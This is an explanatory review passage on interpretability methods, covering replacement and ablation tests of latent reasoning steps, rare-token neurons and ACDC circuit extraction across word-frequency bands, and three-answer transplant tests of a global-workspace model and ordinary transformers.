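Experiments on images show how misleading zeros can be. Latent visual reasoning gives a model that reads images and text a few latent steps in which to form something like a mental picture. During training, developers push these steps towards the encoding of a helper image, often a cropped part of the original. Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, tested four such systems by replacing the steps with material that carried no information about the answer. These are their accuracies, in per cent, on VisCoT, a set of questions about image details:

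| Latent steps | ILVR | LVR | LanteRn | Monet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 62 | 73 | 78 | 76 |
| From part of an unrelated image | 64 | 73 | 78 | 75 |
| Random noise | 61 | 74 | 80 | 71 |
| Zeros | 59 | 76 | 79 | 41 |
| Skipped | 60 | 78 | 79 | 78 |
| From the correct helper image | 63 | 77 | 79 | 77 |

The LanteRn and Monet figures are for versions without reinforcement learning. Monet lost 35 points when zeros replaced its latent steps but scored 78% when it skipped them altogether. The zeros must therefore have disrupted the rest of the model, so the loss is not evidence that Monet needed the steps.

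A harmless replacement and a harmful one therefore do not count equally. If a replacement contains nothing about the problem and accuracy holds up, the model did not need the original content to reach that accuracy. If accuracy falls, the replacement may only have put the model in an unfamiliar state, which is a case of what Li and Janson call spoofing. The mildest replacement therefore sets an upper limit:

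damage from losing the content ≤ smallest damage from any uninformative replacement

For Monet on this test, the limit is zero, however poorly the model performs with zeros. On two other tests, BLINK and V*, Viveiros and colleagues again found that every model had at least one replacement that changed its accuracy by no more than two percentage points.

Choosing the best of four noisy scores makes it more likely that replacing a model's steps will look harmless. Viveiros and colleagues checked for this and found that, on each of the three tests, every model had at least one replacement that did not make it significantly worse. An average score can also stay the same when some answers improve and others get worse. And a model may have a backup for its steps, as GPT-2 small has for its name movers.

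*Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results. Giving Monet the same vector at every latent step of every problem changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.5 points on three tests. In one version of another system, Mirage, values close to zero made the model repeat itself, but noise of normal size made almost no difference.

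### Steps or weights in a chess model

Kshirsagar (2026) asked in *The Weight of Silence* whether improvement from reinforcement learning lies in the latent steps or in the trained weights. The study used Qwen3-14B, trained to analyse a chess position under five headings and then choose a move. Four latent steps replaced the first two sections of the analysis. Reinforcement learning then rewarded good legal moves and penalised illegal ones.

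Kshirsagar applied the same replacements before and after reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of legal moves on 100 positions:

| What fills the four steps | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own vectors | 48 | 58 | 10 |
| One average vector | 48 | 58 | 10 |
| Random noise of normal size | 48 | 60 | 12 |
| Nothing (steps removed) | 44 | 57 | 13 |
| A padding token | 39 | 53 | 14 |
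| Zeros | 1 | 9 | 8 |

The gain is at least as large without the steps as with them, which is good evidence that the gain comes from the weights. The content of the steps also made no measurable difference at either stage. At each step, the vectors for different board positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.992, so they barely depended on the position. In a larger test on 1,000 positions after reinforcement learning, removing the steps lowered performance by a small but statistically reliable 2.0 points, while replacing their vectors with the average vector or with noise had no reliable effect.

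However, the model still wrote the other three sections of its analysis in words, and most of its reasoning may have taken place there. The study also trained only one copy of each model. The model's moves were more often legal but no stronger, and they matched the chess engine's preferred move only 9 or 10% of the time throughout.

Kshirsagar concludes that latent reasoning mainly shapes the weights during training. The replacements don't establish this, because reinforcement learning could have improved the weights without any latent training. A version that reasoned entirely in words, trained with the same reward, improved from 38% to 52% legal moves.

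### Evidence that some steps carry results

Arithmetic provides the best evidence that latent steps can hold useful results. Dilgren and Wiegreffe converted each step into its ten most likely words or numbers and searched these for the intermediate results of a known solution. For a problem about the total time spent on three ten-minute crosswords and eight five-minute sudokus, Coconut's steps gave 30, then 40, then 70.

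The search found a complete solution in 65 to 93% of the problems that the models answered correctly and in 24 to 36% of those they got wrong. It found solutions to other problems only 2 to 8% of the time. The search could use numbers from the question. Without them, it rarely succeeded in three of the four models, because those models' latent steps contained the results of calculations but not the numbers used to calculate them.

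When Dilgren and Wiegreffe changed a number in the question, the decoded results often changed to match. The decoded results therefore depend on the question, but this does not show that the model uses them to produce its answer. Aswal and colleagues could decode intermediate results more easily from the placeholder model than from CODI, although the placeholder model feeds nothing back and scored much lower.

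Aswal and colleagues ran a model on one problem while inserting all the latent steps from another. On GSM8K, this moved the outputs of Coconut and CODI strongly towards the other problem's answer, even though the prompt still described the first problem. It had no such effect on ProsQA. Together with the losses from removing the steps, the GSM8K result is good evidence that these small models use the content of their latent steps for arithmetic.

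*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) also argues that latent steps encode reasoning. Small edits to an early step, aimed at making a particular answer more likely, changed 21.5% or 24.1% of answers, depending on the method. But removing every step changed only 10.7%. The edits show that a chosen signal can steer the model, but the model may still make little use of the steps when they are not edited. Transplanting a whole latent sequence changed 2.5% of answers, while transplanting written reasoning changed 95%.

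Researchers can also draw opposite conclusions from similar results. Kshirsagar discusses Switch, a latent reasoner tested on mathematics. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.3% when zeros replaced the content of its latent steps, by 19.0 points when it skipped the steps, and by 9.5 points when random vectors of normal size replaced the content. Its developers concluded that the steps matter. They tested only problems that the intact model had solved, so accuracy started at 100% and any disturbance could only lower it. The 9.5-point loss is the best upper limit on what the content contributed to those problems.

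### Training the steps to do the work

A model can attend to the question while it generates its answer, so it may learn not to use the latent steps, much as Metis-1.6 learned not to use its memory table. One remedy is to train the steps directly. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compares Coconut and CODI with two methods that do this. CoLaR trains each step to match the average representation of several consecutive tokens of a written solution. SIM-CoT trains the steps so that a decoder can reconstruct the written reasoning from them.

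Without latent steps, CoLaR's accuracy fell almost to zero on GSM8K and to about 50%, the level of guessing, on ProsQA. Some of this loss may come from the unfamiliar format. SIM-CoT's accuracy on ProsQA hardly changed, so making steps readable does not ensure that the model uses them. Cui and colleagues also found that stronger supervision made each step less able to represent several possibilities at once.

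*CALR* (2026) describes the same problem in models that compress images of written reasoning. In one model, training matched the latent steps to discrete codes, but the part that wrote the answer did not use them. Accuracy stayed near 0.53 and was 0.51 when the researchers deleted the steps. Another model needed vectors in the latent positions, but vectors from other problems worked just as well.

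Another remedy is to supply information through the latent steps that the model cannot easily get elsewhere. Viveiros and colleagues hid the relevant part of each image and supplied it only through these steps. The retrained LanteRn model scored 75% with the correct steps and 59 to 61% with uninformative ones. With the images intact, a model trained with placeholders had matched LanteRn at 79%, so the usual training data did little to make the model rely on its steps.

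They then tried a harder task, in which the model was given a Tetris-like shape before and after a rotation and had to apply the same rotation to another shape. It chose the right answer 86% of the time when given steps computed from a picture of the rotation, and 33% of the time when it generated the steps itself. Guessing would give 25%. The model had learned to use helpful steps but not to produce them, and the steps it generated for different problems were almost identical.

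During training, the model was given the correct steps, but in use it had to build each step on its own earlier ones, so errors could accumulate. Better training would probably have to make the answer depend on information in the steps and also train the model on steps it has generated itself. Monet already trains on its own steps, but it uses cropped images that add little to the original, and its answers still don't depend on the steps.

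## Copying rare and common words

Some of the latent reasoning models made little use of a pathway that their designers had given them. Researchers can also mistakenly report separate pathways for two kinds of input that a model handles in the same way. Rare words are a useful test case because they appear seldom in training data and models predict them poorly, so a model might plausibly develop a separate pathway for them.

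### Neurons for rare words

Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Distributed Specialization*, looked for such machinery in the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 and Pythia models. They mean-ablated one neuron at a time and measured how much the model's error on rare tokens changed in either direction. They then ranked the neurons by this influence. On common tokens, influence falls smoothly with rank:

log(influence) = β − κ log(rank)

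*No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025) estimated κ at 1.84 for common tokens, so a neuron's influence falls by a factor of about 3.6 when its rank number doubles. On rare tokens, a small group of top-ranked neurons has more influence than the trend predicts. Liu, Wang and Li found that these rare-token neurons make up about 1% of the layer.

The neurons could form a separate module with its own attention heads to supply it, or they could be scattered through machinery that all tokens use. Liu and colleagues call the scattered arrangement distributed specialisation. To test for a module, both studies built a network of the rare-token neurons, linking neurons whose activity varied together, and calculated its modularity:

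Q = (1 ÷ 2m) × sum of (A_ij − k_i k_j ÷ 2m), over all i and j in the same group

A_ij is the strength of the link between neurons i and j, k_i is the total strength of neuron i's links, and m is the total link strength in the whole network. The subtracted term is the link strength expected if the neurons were connected at random. An algorithm searches for the grouping that gives the highest Q. If four neurons have only two equally strong links, one between neurons 1 and 2 and one between 3 and 4, the best grouping has a Q of 0.5. If all four are equally linked to each other, no grouping has a Q above 0.

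Liu found scores of 0.03 to 0.11 for rare-token neurons and 0.04 to 0.09 for random neurons, which suggests no clustering. In the joint study, rare-token neurons scored 0.27 to 0.39 and random ones 0.15 to 0.19. The difference was statistically reliable in only one of the five models, and Liu and colleagues again concluded that the neurons were not clustered. But the rare-token neurons scored higher in all five models, so the evidence for that conclusion is weak.

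Neither result rules out a module. Both networks contained only the rare-token neurons, so the score measures whether these neurons split into subgroups. Like the four equally linked neurons, a single tightly linked module would score close to 0. Other evidence suggests that the neurons work together. Their activity varied along fewer independent dimensions than that of random neurons in all five models, and *Emergent Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) reports that they tend to be active with each other and not with other neurons. The score cannot show that the neurons are spatially distributed, as the studies describe them, because it uses only their activity. The order of neurons within a feed-forward layer also has no meaning.

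The evidence against special attention routing is somewhat better. Attention patterns for rare and common tokens were very similar (correlation 0.89). In GPT-2 XL, ablating the most influential head lowered the activity of the rare-token neurons by 8.2%, while ablating a random head lowered it by 7.4% and ablating all heads lowered it by 45.3%. So no single head drives these neurons, although a group of heads still might.

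Distributed specialisation means that some neurons in a shared layer are unusually important for rare tokens, but there is no sign of an attention head dedicated to feeding them. Liu describes the findings as correlational and notes that ablation can miss redundancy.

### Extracting 75 circuits for one task

A separate route might also appear in the connections between components. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* by keeping the task fixed and changing only how common the words were. The model reads a sequence such as A B C D … A B C and must continue with D. In the actual prompts, five words come before the target word, ten unrelated words follow it, and then the first five words repeat.

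Makou and colleagues tested five conditions. In four of them, all the words in a prompt came from a single frequency band. Words in the lowest band occur about 1.3 to 4.5 times per million tokens of training text, and those in the highest about 54 to 186 times. The fifth condition, the control, drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. The researchers used only lowercase words and gave each band the same mix of word lengths. They used five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and three samples of prompts per condition, and found one circuit for each combination of model, condition and sample, 75 in total. All the models except the smallest gave the right word at least 92.9% of the time in every condition.

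To find the circuits, they used ACDC, an automated method introduced by Conmy and colleagues in 2023. ACDC treats attention heads and feed-forward layers as points in a graph, with an edge from each component to every later one that reads its output. It works backwards from the model's output and does the following for each edge:

1. It replaces the signal on the edge with the signal from a corrupted prompt. In this task, the corrupted prompt has random words from the same band in place of the repeated ones.
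2. It measures how far the predictions have moved from the intact model's, using KL divergence.
3. If the divergence has risen by less than a fixed threshold, it prunes the edge permanently. Otherwise it restores the edge.

The circuit consists of the edges that remain. Pythia-410M has 80,581 edges, and its circuits contained about 4.4% of them. Every circuit outperformed 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and corrupting only the circuit's edges reduced accuracy to almost zero.

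Redundancy makes ACDC's result partly arbitrary. Suppose edges A and B carry the same information and the threshold is 0.001. If ACDC tests A first, the divergence may rise by only 0.0004 because B still works, and ACDC prunes A. Testing B then raises the divergence by 0.3, so ACDC keeps B. If it had tested B first, it would have kept A instead. A slight change in the prompts can also change which edges ACDC keeps, by moving an edge from just below the threshold to just above it.

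### Different structure, similar function

Makou and colleagues found different circuits for different bands. They used the same measure of overlap as Hanna and colleagues, on which identical circuits score 1. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from different bands scored only 0.37 on average, and 15% of all the edges found appeared in every condition. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were also larger.

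Transfer between bands was also uneven. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two lower bands scored 92.1% on words from the two higher bands, while circuits from the higher bands scored 71.7% on words from the lower ones. These results could easily be mistaken for evidence of a separate pathway for rare words.

But circuits extracted from different samples of the same band overlapped by only 0.39. Most of the structural difference therefore comes from the extraction, not word frequency, although the small gap between bands was statistically reliable in all five models. Differences in difficulty also explain part of the uneven transfer, since even circuits extracted from the lowest band scored only 79.9% on it. Averaged over all conditions, Pythia-1.4B's circuits scored 88% on the condition they came from and 86% on the others.

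Makou and colleagues call this pattern phantom specialisation, a difference in structure without a matching difference in function. As a further test, they started with the core of edges found in all five conditions, added edges specific to one condition, and measured the gain in accuracy. The gains, in percentage points, were as follows:

| Model | On the edges' own condition | On the other conditions | From random edges |
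|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 12.2 | 9.9 | 1.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 30.4 | 28.2 | 2.8 |
| Pythia-410M | 45.0 | 43.4 | 2.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 51.3 | 48.5 | 2.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 75.6 | 73.3 | 1.0 |

The added edges helped almost as much on other conditions as on their own. Makou and colleagues describe them as edges found in only one condition, but this is hard to reconcile with their other results. They report elsewhere that such edges add almost nothing, yet the gains here match the whole gap between the core and the full circuits. The added sets probably included edges shared by two, three or four conditions, which would make the good transfer less surprising.

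The strict core, made of edges found in all five conditions, recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-1.4B and 71% in Pythia-70M. A looser core, made of edges found in at least three conditions, recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in the models above 70 million parameters. Most of its edges carry out the copying, including those of previous-token and induction heads.

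Makou and colleagues also transplanted the residual stream at the last token from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In the models with more than 70 million parameters, the model gave the answer to the prompt the stream came from at least 94% of the time, and transplants within a band worked no better. This is weaker evidence of a shared route than it may seem, because they used the layer where transplants worked best, which was usually late in the network. By then, the stream may already contain the answer, whichever route produced it.

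The models' predictions converged later for rare words than for common ones, about 78 to 90% of the way through the layers compared with 61 to 72%. Makou and colleagues could not identify the cause.

### Whole components or single edges

The way researchers test a circuit can hide these structural differences. Edge-level evaluation preserves normal signals only on the edges that the algorithm selected. Source-level evaluation preserves them on all of a component's outgoing edges if the algorithm selected at least one. If a head sends its output to 50 later components and the algorithm selects three of those edges, edge-level evaluation preserves the signal on those three, while source-level evaluation preserves it on all 50.

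In Pythia-1.4B, the strict core scored about 12% at the edge level and 85 points higher at the source level. In Pythia-70M, the difference was 22 points. Source-level evaluation can therefore make a badly incomplete circuit look almost perfect. It also gives the same score to any two circuits that use the same components, even if their edges differ.

### Could the method detect a real difference?

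Finding no difference means little if the method could not have detected one. To test their method, Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on a cue at the start of the prompt, the model had to either copy the word that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current word or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. This contrast resembles the one between the generalising and memorising circuits that Gibson and colleagues studied.

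Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads impaired copying but not use of the table, while ablating feed-forward layers did the reverse. This double dissociation established, before ACDC was applied, that the rules used different components. In these six models, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. Circuits for the same rule also transferred almost perfectly between samples, whereas the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

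The method can therefore detect two clearly separate routes. It might still miss subtler differences, since the researchers had selected models in which one rule depended on attention and the other on feed-forward layers.

They also repeated the main analysis on subject–verb agreement, using prompts such as "The curtains near the scaffold", which should continue with "are", not "is". The edges again transferred well, keeping 94 to 99% of their benefit in other bands. Rarer words did not consistently produce larger circuits, and the uneven transfer was in the opposite direction in four of the five models. These two features of the copying results are therefore not general effects of word frequency.

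A slight specialisation by word frequency remains possible. The smallest advantage the copying test could reliably detect was 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. Edges did show an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points on their own condition. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the use of scrambled signals, because the advantage disappeared with zero ablation and was not statistically significant with mean ablation. But zero ablation left the three larger models with almost zero accuracy, so no advantage could show. With mean ablation, the advantage in those models was 5 to 7 points, larger than with scrambling but too variable to be significant.

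The main comparison also left out the very rarest words, because too few of them met the matching criteria. ACDC keeps or prunes each edge for all token positions at once, so it cannot show whether two frequency bands use the same edge at different positions. It also treats each feed-forward layer as a single component, so it cannot detect rare-token neurons within the layer. The circuit and neuron studies are therefore compatible, because a model could copy rare and common words through the same connections and still rely on particular neurons to predict rare words in ordinary text, where there is no earlier occurrence to copy.

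### When a different circuit is a different mechanism

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) confirmed that one task can have several valid circuits. They searched GPT-2 for circuits that perform the name task, penalising the reuse of edges, and found two with 1,158 and 1,289 edges that shared only 96. Each scored 100% with all other edges set to zero. They also showed that ACDC's result changes when it visits the heads within a layer in a different order.

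They interpret the two circuits as alternative mechanisms that are both active in the normal model, but their own ablations make it doubtful that the circuits are fully independent. Removing either circuit cut accuracy to about 46%, slightly below chance, even though more than 90% of the other circuit's edges remained. The few edges the circuits share may be essential to both.

Some differences within a task seem to be real. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested 136 pairs of variants of the same task. Both circuits worked on the other variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in seven. Both worked in all nine pairs from a sequence-copying task, which agrees with the results on word frequency. The failures included variants of the name task. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) also argues that different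 mechanisms can produce similar-looking repetition in a model's text.

A single circuit can also contain more than one mechanism. Rai and colleagues extracted a circuit from an equal mixture of addition problems and questions about which object was in which box. The combined circuit contained parts of the circuits for both tasks, so it recovered 92% of the model's performance on addition and 70% on the box questions. The circuit for addition alone failed on the box questions, and the circuit for the box questions alone recovered only 12% on addition.

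The number of circuits therefore does not reveal the number of mechanisms. A cross-condition transfer test gives better evidence, and these studies suggest the following procedure:

1. Keep the task fixed, vary one property of the input, and match the conditions on other properties. Check that the intact model can do the task in every condition.
2. Extract at least three circuits per condition from separate samples, with the same pruning threshold throughout. Makou and colleagues recommend at least five for models with a billion parameters or more.
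3. Compare the overlap between conditions with the overlap between repeated extractions from one condition.
4. Run every circuit on every condition, preserving only the selected edges, and calculate its advantage on each condition's test prompts.
5. Repeat the test with another kind of ablation, and run the whole procedure on a model known to use two separate routes.

The advantage in step 4 is

advantage on condition B = accuracy of B's circuits on B − average accuracy of the other circuits on B

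Both scores in the advantage come from the same prompts, so a difference in difficulty between conditions cannot create an advantage. If B's circuits score 80% on condition B and the other circuits score 78%, the advantage is 2 points, even if all of them score 95% on an easier condition.

An advantage close to zero means the structural differences have little effect on performance. If transfer fails in only one direction, the larger circuit may contain the smaller one. If it fails in both directions, the conditions may depend on different mechanisms. The next step is then to ablate each circuit's distinctive edges in the full model. Separate mechanisms should produce a double dissociation like the one in the two-rule models, unless backup routes compensate for the ablation.

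## A shared workspace and the transplant test

Makou and colleagues found circuits that looked different but did the same work. Conversely, two models can give the same answers, and fail in the same way when a researcher cuts a connection between parts of each model, yet use that connection for different computations.

He and Wu (2026) designed a test for such cases in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*. Their interest comes from global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes that use it. A designer can build a broadcast channel into a network, but training may leave it idle, as happened to the memory table in Metis-1.6.

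### Two memories and one channel

The main model has 6.9 million parameters and answers questions about small invented worlds, each with four objects, four people and four places. One module reads only facts about who holds each object, such as "The holder of football is Jeff". Another reads only facts about where people are, such as "Jeff is in the room". Two more modules have no memory and only compete for the channel. The location module has to answer "Where is the football?", but the fact about who holds it is in the first module. He and Wu call the answering module the receiver and the module with the missing fact the source.

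For each token of the answer, the model runs four rounds:

1. Each memory module forms queries, vectors that determine which facts it retrieves from its own memory. The queries depend on the question, the module's current state and the latest broadcast.
2. Every module writes a packet. The packets of the two memory modules include the words they have just retrieved.
3. The model mixes the packets, using learned weights, into one message that every module receives in the next round.

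After the last round, the output stage reads the receiver's state and the words it retrieved, but not the broadcast. Information from the source can therefore affect the answer only through the receiver. Because He and Wu trained the model on final answers alone, the modules had to learn what to send.

### Three answers instead of two

Suppose the model answers the football question correctly but fails when a researcher sets the broadcast to zero. The source may have sent the name "Jeff", which the receiver then looked up in its own memory. This is what He and Wu call recombination. Or the source may have sent the finished answer, "room", which the receiver only forwarded. This is what they call relay. (The source cannot read locations, but the receiver could have broadcast some in an earlier round.) The model's accuracy is the same in both cases, and it fails in both when the broadcast is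 set to zero.

An ordinary transplant may not help either. Suppose Jeff holds the football in the recipient (the input the model runs on) and Bill holds it in the donor (the input that supplies the message). If Bill is in the hospital in both inputs, the transplant gives "hospital" whether the answer was forwarded or looked up.

He and Wu solve this by also changing where people are. In the recipient, Jeff is in the room with the football and Bill is in the hospital. In the donor, the football is with Bill in the kitchen. They replace the source's packet in the recipient run with its packet from the donor run. There are now three possible answers:

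- "Room" if the receiver ignores the new message.
- "Kitchen" if it forwards the donor's finished answer.
- "Hospital" if it takes Bill's name from the message and looks him up in its own memory.

The last answer is correct in neither input, so the model is unlikely to give it unless it combines information from both.

### The four tests

He and Wu trained four copies of the main model and tested each on 512 questions that require both memories. They chose the questions from the facts, without looking at the models' answers.

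The first test checks whether the models depend on the channel by setting every broadcast to zero. Accuracy on questions that need both memories was 98% with the channel on and fell by 69 to 78 points, depending on the model. Accuracy on questions that need only one memory fell by at most 2.3 points. Without the broadcast, the models scored 21 to 27% on questions that need both memories, while the best possible guesser with only the receiver's memory would score 46 to 53%. This shortfall probably isn't due to zeros being abnormal inputs, because in copies with less training, average broadcasts and broadcasts from other inputs did about as much damage.

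**Content.** The second test is the three-answer transplant. He and Wu replaced the packet from the third round, the last one that the receiver reads. These are the numbers of each answer, out of 2,048:

| Answer | No transplant | After transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's ("room") | 2,006 | 15 |
| Donor's ("kitchen") | 17 | 20 |
| Combined ("hospital") | 9 | 1,990 |
| Other | 16 | 23 |

The transplant produced the combined answer 97% of the time, so the receiver does its own lookup. Transplanting a packet from the fourth round, which no module reads, changed nothing. Transplanting only the part of the packet containing retrieved words produced 1,741 combined answers, while transplanting the rest produced 41.

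**Mechanism.** The message could change the receiver's answer in two ways, by redirecting its memory queries or by altering its internal state directly. The third test separates the broadcast from the queries in the last round:

| Broadcast | Receiver's queries | Combined answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 9 |
| Transplanted | As changed by the transplant | 1,990 |
| Transplanted | Original (restoration) | 9 |
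| Original | As changed by the transplant (installation) | 1,990 |

Restoration completely undid the transplant's effect in 2,047 of 2,048 cases, so the effect depends on the redirected queries. Installation reproduced the transplant's output in 2,047 cases, so those queries are also sufficient to produce it. Restoration alone would not have shown that they are sufficient, because it would also undo the effect if the answer changed only when both the broadcast and the queries changed. In that case, installation would not change the answer.

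Changing the queries by the same amount in random directions left 93 to 97% of the effect intact. The queries also carry a particular name. When a third person, Cara, received the football in another donor prompt, installing the queries from that prompt made the model answer with Cara's location in 572 of 586 cases.

In a global workspace, one message should serve many processes. The last test checks this breadth with two copies of a variant whose source feeds three receivers, which read people's locations, colours and access rights. Transplanting one packet made all three receivers give their own combined answers in 84% of cases, compared with 3% without the transplant.

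A transplant can mislead even when it produces the predicted answer, because it can put a network in a state that never occurs naturally (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025, *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*). Suppose a network's normal states all lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Such a state may be harmless, but it may also switch on a normally inactive pathway that happens to produce the expected answer.

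He and Wu reduce this risk by transplanting whole packets from real runs, although the combination of packet and recipient is still artificial. They also ran the models on ordinary inputs containing the combined facts, in which Bill holds the football and is in the hospital. The transplanted runs gave the same output as these ordinary runs in 2,021 of 2,048 cases, including the models' mistakes. This is good evidence that the transplanted runs use the models' normal computation.

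### Models that ignore, relay or combine

The main models almost always gave the combined answer, so He and Wu built two kinds of small reference network to check that the test can detect relay. In one, the part that produces the answer receives only the source's packet, so the source must do the computing. In the other, the source sends information about a person and the receiver looks that person up. All four networks, two of each kind, answered every question correctly and did much worse without their channel. After the transplant, the first kind gave the donor's answer and the second kind gave the combined answer in all 4,096 cases.

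Another workspace model did not use its broadcast. It had similar modules and a similar competition for the channel, but one module could read every fact. Two trained copies answered all the questions about short stories in which people moved around and picked things up. Replacing the broadcast with a donor's in all four rounds changed none of 2,048 outputs, because the module that read the facts had done both steps itself.

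That workspace may still have been useful, because in this model the output stage could read it too. Setting the workspace to zero at that stage lost 405 of the 2,048 answers. Some of that loss may have occurred because zeros were an unfamiliar input, but the result suggests that the model used the workspace to help produce its output rather than to pass information between modules.

The most direct demonstration comes from two models with the same design and starting point. In both, the source could read both kinds of fact, so it could either send a name or work out the whole answer. For one of them, He and Wu randomised the receiver's relevant facts during training, which made its memory useless. They left the other's intact. Both had reliable facts when tested on 512 questions:

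| Measure | Randomised in training | Intact in training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 512 | 510 |
| Correct with the workspace off | 90 | 119 |
| Donor's answer after an ordinary transplant | 512 | 512 |
| Donor's answer after a three-answer transplant | 512 | 0 |
| Combined answer after a three-answer transplant | 0 | 512 |

The first three measures do not distinguish the two models, but the last two show that one relays and the other combines. He and Wu confirmed this by changing the facts that each module read. The relaying model's answers followed the source's copy of the facts, and the combining model's answers followed the receiver's copy.

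Randomising the receiver's facts in a quarter of the relevant training examples was enough to make four more models relay in 428 to 512 of 512 cases. Without this randomisation, models whose source could read everything still combined rather than relayed. The architecture therefore allowed both computations, and the training data determined which one the model learned.

### Used but not necessary

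In all the models that communicated, the workspace was the only channel between the two memories. Larger networks usually have several routes, so He and Wu added a second one, a learned connection that passed information directly between the two memory modules in each round. They trained two such models and switched the workspace off in half of the training examples, so that the models also learned to work with the second route alone.

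These dual-route models had less training than the main models and answered only about 71% of questions correctly. He and Wu then disabled each route in two ways, by setting it to zero and by scrambling it with signals from other inputs. These are the numbers of correct answers, out of 512:

| Intervention | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 364 | 363 |
| Workspace set to zero | 342 | 357 |
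| Workspace scrambled | 268 | 279 |
| Second route set to zero | 363 | 366 |
| Second route scrambled | 240 | 304 |
| Both set to zero | 120 | 147 |
| Both scrambled | 109 | 124 |

Zeroing the workspace alone removed only 22 and 6 answers. Zeroing both routes removed 244 and 216, far more than the combined losses from zeroing each route separately. This pattern is expected when either route is enough. A researcher who did not know about the second route might wrongly conclude from the first result that the workspace does almost nothing.

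Scrambling the workspace did much more damage, with losses of 96 and 84 answers. The models had been trained with an empty workspace and could fall back on the second route, but a scrambled message looks genuine and can lead the receiver to the wrong fact. Most of this damage therefore comes from false information rather than the loss of true information. As with the latent reasoning steps, the smaller loss, here from emptying the workspace, is the better guide to necessity.

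False information in the workspace complicates a test of whether a model needs the pathway, but it helps show whether the model uses it, because a model that ignored the workspace could not be misled by a wrong message. General disruption could also cause wrong answers, so He and Wu used the three-answer transplant to check for one particular wrong answer.

Transplanting a single packet changed 76 outputs in the first model and 134 in the second to the combined answer. Random noise of the same size changed 3 and 2 outputs, respectively. Restoration and installation both worked in 305 of the 309 cases where the transplant changed the output. The models therefore used the content of the workspace, even though they could do nearly as well without it.

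Transplanting all three packets that the receiver reads moved 158 and 211 outputs, and transplanting only the signals on the second route moved 171 and 123. Each route can redirect the answer while the other still carries the original information. Restoring the receiver's queries also undid the second route's effect, because both routes act by changing those queries. The query tests can therefore show where the receiver uses information, but not which route brought it.

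Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses a standard example from philosophy to illustrate this gap between causing something and being necessary for it in neural networks. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so neither was necessary, but it would be odd to say that neither broke it. In a second case, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, and Billy's is only a backup. Mueller compares this second case to self-repair, and recommends that researchers inject signals as well as remove them.

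A pathway is used if its content affects the answer while the other routes are working, and necessary if the behaviour fails without it. The dual-route workspace is used but not necessary. Conversely, the component in the earlier worked example that always outputs 10 is necessary but carries no information about the input.

The dual-route result shows that zero ablation can miss a pathway that the model uses, but not how often this happens in ordinary models. He and Wu had trained these models to tolerate that ablation. When they added the second route without forcing the models to use it, it stayed almost completely idle. Mueller also notes that several causes of one effect in a neural network usually add up, so removing any one of them measurably changes the effect.

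The transplant also makes the two routes carry conflicting information, which never happened in the training examples. The number of answers the transplant changes therefore measures each route's influence when the two conflict, which may differ from how much it contributes when both carry the same information.

### Transplants in ordinary language models

He and Wu adapted the three-answer design from earlier experiments on ordinary transformers. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) gave 18 models prompts containing a text and a question about it. They then replaced the residual stream at the last token of one prompt (the recipient) with the stream from another (the donor). In Pythia-2.8B, replacing it before layer 13 had no effect, while replacing it after layer 27 produced the donor's answer. At layers 15 and 16, the model answered the donor's question from the recipient's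 text. For example, if the donor's question was about the city in its story and the recipient's story was set in Paris, the model answered "Paris".

This combined answer had at least 70% of the correct answer's normal probability in 98 of 106 pairs of model and task. But the orderly division into stages did not hold for single components. Some attention heads in Pythia helped retrieve the city only when it had a particular name, such as Cusco.

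Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found a similar sequence in Llama-3-70B, using stories in which two people fill containers with drinks. In one example, the recipient's answer was "coffee" and the donor's was "tea". Transplanting the stream at the last token between layers 34 and 52 gave "beer", which was neither answer. In those layers the stream contains a pointer to a drink's place in the story, and the model looks up the drink at that place in the recipient's story. After layer 56 the transplant gave "tea", because the stream already contained the drink itself. A transplant can therefore look like recombination at one layer and relay at another.

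He and Wu tried the content and query tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. They first asked the model who owned something, and it answered with a name. The next message listed people's locker codes and asked for that person's code. Replacing the layer-4 activity at the name with activity from a donor run raised the number of combined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128.

An ordinary transformer has no separate memory queries to restore, so He and Wu restored or installed the attention weights from the answer position to earlier tokens in layers 20 to 27. Both tests worked in 70 of the 72 cases in which the transplant changed the output, compared with 2 of 72 for random attention weights. Mean-ablating the information available to later positions from the name only reduced the number of correct answers from 100 to 69 out of 128, so the model could often find the owner by another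 route.

The Qwen experiment is good evidence that the model uses the name to look up the code. It does not really test recombination against relay, because the name came before the list of codes. A transformer cannot attend to later text, so the activity at the name could not have contained a finished answer to pass on.

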